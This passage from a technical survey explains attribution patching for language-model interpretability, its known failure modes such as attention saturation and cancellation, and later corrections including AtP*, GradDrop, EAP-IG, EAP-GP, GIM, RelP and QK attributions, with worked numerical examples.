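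Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also conclude that the right method depends on its purpose, but they add a requirement that Integrated Hessians fails. If a function is a pure interaction between certain features, no smaller group of them should receive any credit. Together with completeness and two weaker conditions, a version of this rule leaves only one way to score groups of every size, and for pairs this is the four-term difference. They propose a corrected version of Integrated Hessians that first assigns single and pairwise effects by the exact formula, then uses the path integral only to divide what remains among larger groups. For x₁·x₂ it gives the pair the full 1. But it needs the output with both members of each pair switched on, so it requires all the runs that the second derivatives were meant to avoid.

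## Attribution patching and its two known failures, 2023 to 2024

Le Cun and colleagues needed second derivatives because they had trained their network to a minimum of its error, where the first derivatives are zero. A logit difference is normally not at a minimum on the original input, so its gradient contains information about what each patch would do. Attribution patching keeps only the first sum in the expansion of F(t), which depends on this gradient, and so estimates the effect of patching component i as g_i.

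Nanda described the method in *Attribution Patching* in 2023, after starting the work at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022. Nanda presented it as a fast way to find components worth patching exactly, and did not claim that it could replace exact patching.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

The procedure has three steps. The experimenter runs the model on the contrasting input and saves the activations, then does the same on the original input. The third step is a backward pass from the score of the original run. This is the procedure that training uses to find the derivative of the error with respect to each weight. On the way, it computes the derivative of the score with respect to every activation, and attribution patching keeps these numbers. The estimate for component i is then

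g_i = δ_i · ∂F/∂a_i

which means multiplying each entry of the patch direction by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products. No further runs are necessary, however many components there are.

The gradient for an early component covers every path from it to the output, including those through later layers. Attribution patching therefore accounts for how later layers respond, but it assumes they respond to the whole patch at the same rate as to a very small change.

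Nanda estimates how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, which is 30,000 times less.

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch. In his experiments, Nanda mostly copied activations from the original run into the contrasting run, so he took the gradient on the contrasting input. The arithmetic is the same in either direction, but the estimates can differ a great deal because the gradient at one input may not resemble the gradient at the other.

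Linear estimates also add up within a layer. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates over token positions. This does not work across layers. If i affects the score only through j, and everything is linear, the estimates for i and j each include the full effect, so their sum counts it twice.

### Where Nanda expected failures

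Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Some of the comparisons involved activations inside the attention heads. A head computes three vectors at each position, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key determines how much attention the earlier position receives. The head then mixes the values and passes on the result.

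The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of most layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream as a whole. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best for small changes, but these patches replace a large part of the stream. Part of the result surprised Nanda, who had expected patches of the stream near the final layer to work almost perfectly.

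Layer normalisation makes the first-order estimate less accurate for large patches. Before each layer, the model rescales the residual stream to a fixed length, so only changes in the stream's direction affect the rescaled vector. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) worked out the resulting error in *AtP* for a model that only rescales. If the patched vector has the same length as the original but points at an angle θ to it, the first-order estimate misses the true output by 1 − cos θ times the output's length, so at a right angle the error is as long as the output.

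Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant in the backward pass. This gives the exact answer when the patch leaves the stream's length unchanged, but when the patch only lengthens the stream, it predicts a change that does not occur. Kramár and colleagues expect the method to help with patches of the whole stream but generally not with patches of heads or neurons, although they did not test this in a language model.

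Nanda also listed circuits that depend on a few MLP layers, early layers of circuits with many steps, attention weights that start very close to 0 or 1, and dependence on several features at once. For example, a name mover needs a query that carries "John is duplicated" and keys that carry the positions of the names. Attribution patching varies one feature while holding the others fixed, so in Nanda's words it "will neglect any interaction terms".

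Backup heads gave an unexpected result. When an exact patch disables a name mover, later heads compensate, so the measured effect is small. The linear estimate could still be large, because the compensation is far from linear and only cancels the damage over the full step. Nanda considered this error useful in some ways, since it highlights a redundant head that exact patching misses. However, the linear estimate does not reliably highlight redundancy. In the softened OR gate from the first section, σ(8 − 6t₁ − 6t₂), either component can also stand in for the other, but the linear estimate is far smaller than the exact single effect.

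### Extending the estimate to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to a network's *edges*, the connections from an earlier component's output to a later component's input. An exact patch of the edge from component i to component j changes what j receives from i, while every other component still receives i's original output. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so patching edges one by one takes even more computation than patching components one by one.

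Edge attribution patching avoids this because the input to j is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Changing any term of a sum changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into j share one gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to j's input. The score for the edge from i to j is the change in i's output multiplied by this gradient, and one backward pass computes the gradients for all edges. Nanda had already computed such scores for all pairs of heads.

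An edge score estimates how much of component i's effect passes directly through component j, which is different from the interaction between them. For example, in a linear chain from i to j to the output, the edge carries the whole effect, but the interaction I_ij, defined with additive shifts, is zero.

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which tests edges by exact patching, on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had traced by hand. Edge attribution patching matched the known circuit best on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. But on one task, completing Python docstrings in a four-layer model, the estimates agreed only weakly with the effects measured by exact edge patching (R² = 0.27). The slope of the best-fitting line was 0.53, so the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured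 effects.

Syed and colleagues examined the worst cases by gradually moving the activation from its original value to the contrasting one. The score rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change. The edges in these cases all started at the model's embeddings, the initial vectors of the residual stream. They recommend using edge attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. A method can recover a good part of a circuit even when its individual estimates are wrong, as long as the important edges score higher than the others.

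Attribution patching fails completely when the score is the KL divergence, which ACDC's designers recommended. The KL divergence measures how far patching moves the model's predictions from the original ones. It is zero at the unpatched run and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where the gradient and therefore every first-order estimate is zero. Le Cun and colleagues faced the same problem with the training error. Syed and colleagues used logit differences and similar scores instead of the KL divergence.

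### Saturation

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out the first systematic study of these errors in 2024. They call attribution patching AtP and their improved version AtP*. They were interested in very large models such as Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position that one could patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Researchers use the estimates as a filter. They rank components by the absolute value of the estimate and then patch them exactly, starting at the top. An overestimate wastes one run, but an underestimate is more serious because it may place an important component so far down the list that nobody patches it. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for *false negatives*, components with large true effects and small estimates, and identified two causes.

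The first is saturation, mostly in attention. Let s_t be the attention score for position t, which comes from the dot product of the query and the key at t. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_t = e^(s_t) / (e^(s_t) + R)

Here R is the sum of e^(s_k) over all the other positions. Patching the key at position t changes s_t and leaves R alone. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s_t) gives

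w_t = 1 / (1 + R·e^(−s_t)) = σ(s_t − log R)

When only one key varies, softmax is the logistic function σ shifted sideways by log R. Its slope is w_t(1 − w_t), which is close to zero when the weight w_t is close to 0 or 1.

The gate σ(8 − 6t₁ − 6t₂) is an attention weight of this kind when only t₁ changes. The true effect of the patch is −0.119, but the first-order estimate, the slope at the unpatched run, is −0.0020, which is 59 times too small.

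The table shows how the size of the error depends on where the weight starts and ends.

| Attention weight before and after the patch | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 to 0.8808 | −0.119 | −0.0020 |
| 0.9997 to 0.0180 | −0.982 | −0.0040 |
| 0.8808 to 0.9997 | +0.119 | +0.630 |
| 0.0180 to 0.9997 | +0.982 | +0.212 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | +0.400 | +0.356 |

In the second row, the patch moves almost all of the head's attention elsewhere, and the estimate is 244 times too small. The third row is the first patch in reverse. It starts on the steep part of the curve and ends on the flat part, so the estimate is five times too large. An exact patch would soon reveal this error. Moderate changes cause little error, as in the last row, which is Nanda's example of a favourable case.

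### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues remove this error by calculating the softmax step exactly and approximating only what comes after it. For a query, they combine the query from the contrasting run with the keys from the original run, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight:

estimate for the query = Σ_k (new w_k − original w_k) · ∂F/∂w_k

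The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so it is linear in the attention weights. If the score is also linear in the head's output, the corrected estimate is exact. On the gate, the corrected estimate would be −0.119.

Keys are harder, because one key affects the attention weights at every later position. Changing one weight also changes all the others in the same row, since they must add up to 1. On a prompt of T tokens, recomputing T weights for each of T queries and each of T keys takes on the order of T³ operations.

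A shortcut reduces this to T². When only the score for position t changes, the other weights keep their proportions to one another. Suppose the weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the patch lowers the first to 0.45. The other two must now share 0.55 in the ratio 4 to 1, so they become 0.44 and 0.11. It is enough to find the new weight at t, which the logistic function provides, and everything else follows by scaling. If G_k stands for the gradient on weight k, the estimate for this key and one query is

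[(new w_t − w_t) / (1 − w_t)] · (G_t − Σ_k w_k·G_k)

The last sum is the same for every key, so the program computes it once per query. It then adds up the results over all queries that can attend to position t. The correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes and needs no additional backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues compared the true and estimated ranks of every attention component in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the contrasting prompt used Beijing. Many queries and keys ranked far too low in the uncorrected estimates. Patching these often changed an attention weight substantially, as the saturation explanation predicts. The correction moved most of them up.

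This correction only fixes the error from the nonlinearity directly after the query or key. A similar error would arise at the activation function of an MLP neuron, but Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after this function, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate it. Any error from curvature in later layers remains. In 2026 Zhang and Wang argued that such local corrections miss most of the error because they don't account for this curvature.

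### Cancellation

The second cause of false negatives can occur even when no single step is badly wrong. A component that writes to the residual stream affects the score in two ways. Its *direct effect* travels along the stream to the output while all other components keep their original activations. Its *indirect effect* passes through later components whose activations change as a result. The *total effect*, which activation patching measures, is roughly the sum of the two.

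Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. The direct effect is nearly linear and easy to estimate, but the indirect effect passes through softmax and other nonlinear functions. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. If the gradient understates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.19, which is off by the same amount but still large enough to notice.

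Language models often contain later components that oppose earlier ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by adding −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The experiment replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Later attention layers then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally push down the most likely token, did so less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

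If indirect effects cancel 70% of a direct effect of 1.00, the total is 0.30, and a 10% error in the indirect part changes this to 0.23 or 0.37. That error is tolerable for a filter. Estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more only if the direct and indirect effects cancel almost completely, which must be less common than the two having opposite signs.

McGrath and colleagues found that the responses were roughly linear, and newer evidence supports this. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of this judgement. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. For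 68 of the units, the contribution followed a straight line, and 52 of these lines sloped against the changed neurons. The lines predicted held-out intermediate steps with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

The opposition is therefore already active in the unpatched model, and a gradient taken there can detect it. If later units responded only after a patch had passed some threshold, the gradient would miss their response entirely. But even a nearly linear response leaves an error of several per cent, which is enough to hide a component when its effect and the opposing response almost cancel. Ahmad and colleagues selected units by the words they promote or suppress, so the proportion of opposing units may be different elsewhere in the models.

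### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues propose breaking up the sum before its parts can cancel. Their method, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers. Each pass zeroes the gradient through a different layer's contribution to the residual stream, which amounts to assuming that this layer doesn't respond to the patch. This gives L estimates for every component, each without the paths through one layer. GradDrop sums their absolute values and divides by L − 1.

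The divisor is L − 1 because the estimate that drops the component's own layer is always zero. If no later layer matters to a component, the other L − 1 estimates all equal the ordinary estimate, and GradDrop returns its absolute value.

In the example above, suppose the model has ten layers, the component is in layer 2, and the whole indirect effect passes through layer 7. The ordinary estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. Dropping layer 7 gives 1.00, dropping layer 2 gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight layers gives 0.01. The sum is 1.08, and dividing by nine gives 0.12. This is twelve times the ordinary estimate, so the component is much more likely to get an exact patch.

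The estimate of 0.12 is close to the true total of 0.10 only by coincidence. With 40 layers the same calculation gives 0.035, because 38 of the estimates are still 0.01. GradDrop scores are useful for ranking components, but they do not measure the size of an effect, and taking absolute values removes its sign.

GradDrop needs no new forward passes, but it needs L additional backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the program reuses intermediate results. It can be combined with the correction for queries and keys because that correction only needs gradients with respect to the attention weights, and each backward pass supplies them. AtP* combines these two changes.

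The direct evidence for cancellation is limited. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop rescued most clearly on the city prompt, and divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with 10 in the worked example and a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. Cancellation predicts high ratios like the first two. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the indirect effect removes 81% and 92% of the direct effect respectively. The third neuron has no direct effect, so a conflict between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low estimate. Two indirect paths with opposite signs could, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

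### How much the corrections helped

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of experiments covered the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads, and the other covered MLP neurons, both treating each token position separately. The prompts were the city pair, an indirect-object pair, two unrelated passages of text, and two larger collections, one of 120 indirect-object pairs and one of 100 pairs that required "a" or "an". The score was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

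The researchers counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the K components with the largest true effects, including the passes spent on the estimates. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than all the alternatives they tried, which included patching components in random order, in blocks, or in random groups. AtP* often reduced the number further, mainly by finding the last few important components. The remaining false negatives mattered much less when the researchers required only 90% of the top components, so these false negatives were a small minority. The methods did only slightly worse on the unrelated passages, where the patches were not aimed at any particular circuit.

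GradDrop helped less on the larger collections of prompt pairs. Whether two effects cancel depends on the prompt, so a component hidden on one pair usually shows up on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single prompt pairs. For collections, they recommend the query and key correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

In these experiments, Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank components, but not how closely they match the true effects. They did not count false positives, because exact patching removes those. They also found that AtP* did noticeably worse on the indirect-object collection when they patched in the reverse direction, from the original run into the contrasting one, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem of backup, because a head whose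 work other heads take over has a small total effect and would still rank low.

### Testing for missed components

Because AtP* gives no guarantee, Kramár and colleagues added a test that puts an upper bound on the size of any missed effect. They repeatedly patch a new random subset of the components and measure the change in the score. For each component, they compare the average change when the subset included it with the average when it did not. If effects add up, the difference between the two averages is the component's own effect, and every run provides information about all components.

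The test sets aside the components that AtP* ranked highest, 1,024 in the published examples. The hypothesis is that at least one of the rest has an effect of size θ or more, and researchers reject it for that θ if the averages make it improbable. The smallest θ they can reject is an upper limit on any effect they have missed, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. In one example, AtP* had missed a fairly large effect, and the limit approached that effect after a moderate number of runs. In another, with no large missed effect, the limit kept falling as they added runs.

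The assumption that effects add up is the assumption that interactions are absent, and Kramár and colleagues calculate what happens when it fails. Let p be the probability that a subset includes any given component. Whenever component i is in the subset, each other component j is there too with probability p, and brings its interaction with i. In a model with only pairwise interactions, the expected result for component i is therefore

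effect of i + p · Σ_j I_ij

where I_ij is here the interaction under ordinary overwriting patches. This is the only place where interactions enter the method, and they enter as an error. For a component of the gate, whose partner is the only other component it interacts with, p = 0.01 would change the result from −0.119 to −0.126. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, after finding that larger ones did consistently worse.

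### No estimate for pairs

The same runs give almost no information about particular pairs, because at p = 0.01 two given components occur together in only one subset out of 10,000. The test bounds only the effects of single components, so a pair of backups with small separate effects and a large joint effect can easily pass it.

Neither correction accounts for interactions between components. On the gate, the query and key correction replaces both estimates of −0.0020 with the exact single effects, but still omits the whole interaction of −0.744.

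Suppose the query and key in an attention score are single numbers, both 1 on the original input and both 3 on the contrasting one. Their product is 1 originally, 3 after patching either one, and 9 after patching both. Patching each alone adds 2, but patching both adds 8, so the interaction is 8 − 2 − 2 = 4, which is the product of the changes in the query and the key. Kramár and colleagues combine patched queries with original keys, and original queries with patched keys, but never patched queries with patched keys, so their correction omits this term.

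GradDrop involves two places in the network, the component and the layer it drops. The difference between the estimates with and without that layer is the part of the component's linear effect that passes through it. Like an edge score, this difference can be large even in a linear network, which has no interactions.

Nanda suggested that an experimenter who already knows some of the components that matter can patch these exactly, then run attribution patching on the patched model to look for the next one. On the gate, with component 2 already patched, the estimate for component 1 is −0.630 instead of −0.0020. Nanda proposed this as a search strategy, but the difference between the two estimates, −0.628, is also a fair approximation to the interaction of −0.744. The strategy requires a new forward and backward pass for each component patched first, and each pair of passes gives estimates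 for all possible partners. Like every first-order estimate, these still depend on where the slope is taken. The methods that followed in 2024 and 2025 mostly tried to reduce this dependence for single components, by averaging gradients along a path or by changing the rules of the backward pass.

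## Path averaging and modified gradients, 2024 to 2025

Path averaging replaces the slope at the unpatched run with the average slope over several partly patched runs. What this average measures depends on which components change along the path.

### Moving one component or all of them

Suppose dial i moves from 0 to 1 while every other dial stays at 0. The average slope along this path is the exact separate effect of component i, however curved the function is. But computing this average takes several forward and backward passes for each component, while an ordinary activation patch gives the same number in one forward pass.

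Averaging takes little compute only when all components move together, because each backward pass then gives the slope for every component. But halfway along this path, each component's slope is measured with all the others half patched. For F = t₁·t₂, the slope with respect to t₁ is t₂. If t₁ moves alone, t₂ stays at 0, so the slope is also 0, which is the correct separate effect for component 1. On the joint path, t₂ rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is ½ and component 1 scores ½. By symmetry, component 2 also scores ½.

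The same calculation works for any F with no terms above second order:

joint-path score of i = F(i) − F(0) + ½ Σ_{j≠i} I_ij

Each component receives its exact separate effect plus half of every interaction it takes part in. The softened OR gate has higher-order terms, but because the gate is symmetric, the formula still gives its Integrated Gradients score, −0.491. A joint-path score therefore includes a component's interactions only as a sum. It does not show which partner each interaction involves, and positive and negative interactions can cancel.

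### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the joint path with edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the original and contrasting inputs in m different proportions and runs the model forward and backward on each blend. The score for the edge from component i to component j is

δ_i · (1/m) Σ_k ∂F/∂(input of j), with the derivative taken on blend k

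They use m = 5, so the method takes about five times as long as ordinary edge attribution patching.

EAP-IG blends only the embeddings, so the activations inside the model follow curved paths between their two values. An exact integral would multiply each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average gradient by the whole displacement, so its scores, unlike those of Integrated Gradients, need not add up to the full effect. Marks and colleagues (2024) blend the activations themselves, one layer at a time. This keeps interactions between layers out of the scores, but components of the same layer still move together. The number of passes also grows with the model's depth. In tests by Hanna and colleagues, this method did about as well as EAP-IG.

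Blended inputs also make the KL divergence usable as a score, because its gradient is not zero on them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG, with and without the KL divergence, alongside the original method, and notes that all of these methods need a contrasting input that lines up with the original input.

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by the circuits each selects in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges in their analysis. They kept a circuit's edges intact, replaced all others with their values from the contrasting run, and measured the model's score on a scale from 0 (the contrasting run) to 1 (the original run). They call this score *faithfulness*.

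EAP-IG matched or beat edge attribution patching (EAP) on all six tasks. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. On the indirect-object task, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both methods, but quickly passed 0.8 for circuits chosen by exact patching.

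EAP-IG found faithful circuits even though it did not consistently estimate the effects of single patches better than edge attribution patching. Its scores correlated with the exact effects at above 0.8 on every task, always higher than edge attribution patching's scores did. But their average error was not consistently lower, and they ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Their ranking overlapped more with the exact ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges.

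The joint path offers a possible explanation. A faithfulness test on a circuit of 1,000 edges patches the other 97% of edges at once, so the result depends on interactions that exact single patches leave out. A score that includes half of each interaction could therefore select a better circuit than the exact separate effects. On one task, which asks for the category of a word such as "diamonds", EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while exact single patches did not. But Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have scored well by omitting heads that work against the right answer, and the indirect-object result is evidence against this explanation.

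They also tried averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path, with no blends in between. EAP-IG beat this method on only one of the six tasks. If F has no terms above second order, the slope changes at a constant rate along the path, so the average of its two end values equals its average over the whole path. The gate is flat at both ends, so the two-ended average gives only −0.054, while five blends give −0.474 and the exact average is −0.491. The two-ended average's good results on the tasks suggest that few important edges behaved like the gate.

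### Choosing a different path

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe an edge in the indirect-object task that did behave like the gate. Its gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so they concluded that EAP-IG wastes steps in saturated regions. Their method adapts the path to the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the contrasting activation. It then averages the gradients at the points it visits and multiplies the average by the total change in activation, as EAP-IG does.

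An exact average must still include the flat stretches of a path, where the gradient is small because the score barely changes. Steps there cause an error only if too few of the others land on the steep part, and on the gate five were enough. Avoiding flat regions can make the estimate too large. If every step on the gate's joint path fell near its steepest point, where the slope is −1.5 for each dial, the two scores would add up to −3, although the full effect is −0.982. EAP-GP scores are therefore better suited to ranking edges than to estimating effects.

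The table gives the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small for two circuit sizes, and the running time for the larger one.

| Method | Faithfulness, 2.5% of edges kept | Faithfulness, 1.9% kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 50.2% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 65.1% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 65.2% | 232.5 s |

EAP-GP's gain of 17.7 percentage points over EAP-IG at the larger circuit size almost disappeared when the circuit was slightly smaller. In GPT-2 XL, with 2.4% of edges kept, EAP-GP reached 83.0% and EAP-IG 81.3%. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the advantage was more consistent, at 4 to 23 points. Using more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, which would be surprising if the method were approximating an integral.

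### Redundancy inside one attention head

Other researchers kept a single backward pass but changed how it treats particular operations. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, started from a form of redundancy they call *attention self-repair*. It occurs when two positions that receive much of a head's attention carry similar information. Lowering one position's attention score makes softmax shift weight to the other, so the head's output hardly changes. This happens within a single head, unlike compensation by backup heads.

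For example, suppose a head's attention scores are 4, 4 and 0 for three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. A contrasting input would lower each of the first two scores to −4.

| Scores lowered | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 |
| first | 0.000, 0.982, 0.018 | 0.982 |
| both | 0.018, 0.018, 0.965 | 0.035 |

Lowering either score alone changes the output by −0.009, but lowering both changes it by −0.956, so the interaction is −0.938. The query and key correction of Kramár and colleagues would give each separate effect exactly, as −0.009, and both positions would still look unimportant.

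The gradient is small for the same reason. If w_k is the attention weight on position k and G_k is the gradient with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to score j is

w_j · Σ_k w_k·(G_j − G_k)

A term is large only if position k has a substantial weight and contributes something different from position j. In the example, position 2 has a substantial weight but the same value, and position 3 has a different value but almost no weight. The slope is 0.495 × 0.009 = 0.0045, which gives a first-order estimate of −0.036 for each score. The cross term at the unpatched run is −0.285, which has the right sign and shows the redundancy but is less than a third of the exact interaction.

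Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the 1% most important attention weights in several language models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. Every input contained some, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, lowering the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone.

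### The three changes in GIM

Their method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts at once. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and changes the backward pass in three places.

The first change addresses self-repair. Before computing the gradient through softmax, the program recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature T, dividing every score by T before exponentiating. With T = 2, the weights in the example become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The third position now has enough weight to affect the formula, and the slope rises from 0.0045 to 0.030 (or 0.015 if the program keeps the factor 1/T from differentiating at that temperature). With a slope of 0.030, the estimate for each score is −0.24, and the two estimates together account for half of the joint effect.

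This is much further from the true single effect of −0.009, as intended. But no derivation connects the temperature to the size of a joint effect. Edin and colleagues developed the rule by trial and error and chose T = 2 from results on one model and two datasets. The rule also assumes that a patch always changes all the interacting scores, an assumption they call naive. If a component feeds the key at only one of the two positions, the correct value is −0.009.

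The second change holds the rescaling factor of layer normalisation constant, as Nanda had suggested. Removing a component's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so layer normalisation magnifies what remains. Holding the factor constant removes this compensation from the gradient.

The third change, *gradient normalisation*, corrects double counting in products whose factors both depend on the same component. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an activation X = 3 determines a query 4X = 12 and a key 5X = 15, so the attention score is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but multiplying X by the gradient gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, because the full product is counted once through the query and once through the key. GIM therefore halves the gradient where queries are multiplied by keys, where attention weights are multiplied by values, and in the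 gates of MLP layers.

Halving is exact here only because the contrasting value is zero. If X falls from 3 to 2 instead, the score falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The gradient estimate is 120, and halving it gives 60, which is further from the true change. A second-order correction is exact in both cases. The score is 20X², so its second derivative is 40, and the correction subtracts half of 40 times the squared step. This gives 360 − 180 = 180 when X falls to 0 and 120 − 20 = 100 when it falls to 2. Edin and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a component may contribute much more to the query than to the key, in which case nothing needs halving.

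### How well GIM finds circuits

GIM had the highest average performance ratio, 2.13, on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four kinds of task and four language models. EAP-IG scored 1.56, edge attribution patching 0.93 and random selection 0.27. The ratio compares circuits of many sizes with the whole model. An average above 1 means that some circuits score higher than the model, which is possible because they can leave out components that oppose the answer. GIM did about as well as EAP-IG on the benchmark's other measure, how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Its advantage may therefore come mostly from distinguishing helpful components from opposing ones, as Edin and colleagues also suggest.

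Exact patching of single edges was feasible in three of the eleven combinations of model and task. It scored slightly higher than GIM in one (2.30 to 2.24) and clearly lower in the other two (1.21 to 2.02 and 0.85 to 2.47). This is better evidence than the category task that the exact effects of patching edges one at a time can be a poor guide to which edges to remove together. A high benchmark score therefore does not show that a method estimates patching effects accurately. For this reason, Zhang and Wang later treated estimation accuracy, interactions and circuit faithfulness as separate goals.

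Self-repair also seems to account for only a small part of GIM's success. The researchers removed each change in turn and tested how well the scores identified important words in the input. For yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2 2B, removing the words ranked highest by the full method lowered the model's confidence by 0.59. The drop was 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalisation, and 0.09 without gradient normalisation. For some other combinations of task and model, the method improved without the temperature change. These tests compared each word with a blank space, which is closer to removing the word than to swapping it for a similar one. They may therefore favour halving more than circuit experiments would, because those usually contrast very similar inputs.

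### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes more of the backward pass. It takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer. Like GIM, RelP holds the normalisation factor constant and halves the gradient in MLP gates. It also treats the attention weights as constants. The activation function GeLU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP holds this factor constant, so the slope becomes Φ(x).

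That is the slope of the straight line from zero to the current point on the GeLU curve. It predicts the exact change when a patch sets x to zero, but generally not when the patch sets x to another value. The halving rule has the same limitation.

RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. On 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in each of eight models, it generally agreed better with exact patching than attribution patching did. The largest reported gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. In GPT-2 small, the improvement was clearest in the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where Nanda had found attribution patching least reliable.

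The gains were smaller for attention outputs, likely because treating attention weights as constants blocks every path through a later query or key. S-inhibition heads work mainly through such a path, since they change where the name mover heads attend.

### Frozen attention and QK attributions

Researchers at Anthropic froze attention for a different purpose in their 2025 work on circuit tracing. They built *attribution graphs*, in which the nodes are features and each edge shows how much one feature contributes to a later one. They held the attention patterns constant so that these contributions would be linear and add up. This also removes every interaction in which one feature determines where a head attends and another supplies the information it copies.

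*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word.

Their solution, *QK attributions*, uses the fact that an attention score before softmax is bilinear. This means it is linear in the residual stream at the query position when the key position is fixed, and the other way round. A sparse autoencoder writes each of the two streams as a sum of features, and multiplying out the sums gives

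score = Σ_i Σ_j x_i·y_j·(u_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for bias and reconstruction error

Here x_i and u_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, y_j and v_j are those of feature j at the key position, and the matrix W combines the head's query and key transformations. The terms add up to the attention score if any normalisation before the head is treated as linear.

Each term in the double sum corresponds to one pair of features and equals their exact interaction in the score when a patch sets both activations to zero, regardless of what the other features contribute. Because the term is a simple product, a second-order estimate of it has no error.

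In one experiment, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. In the first group, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In the second group, the signs were reversed. These effects depended on the combination of colour and fruit. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in only the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

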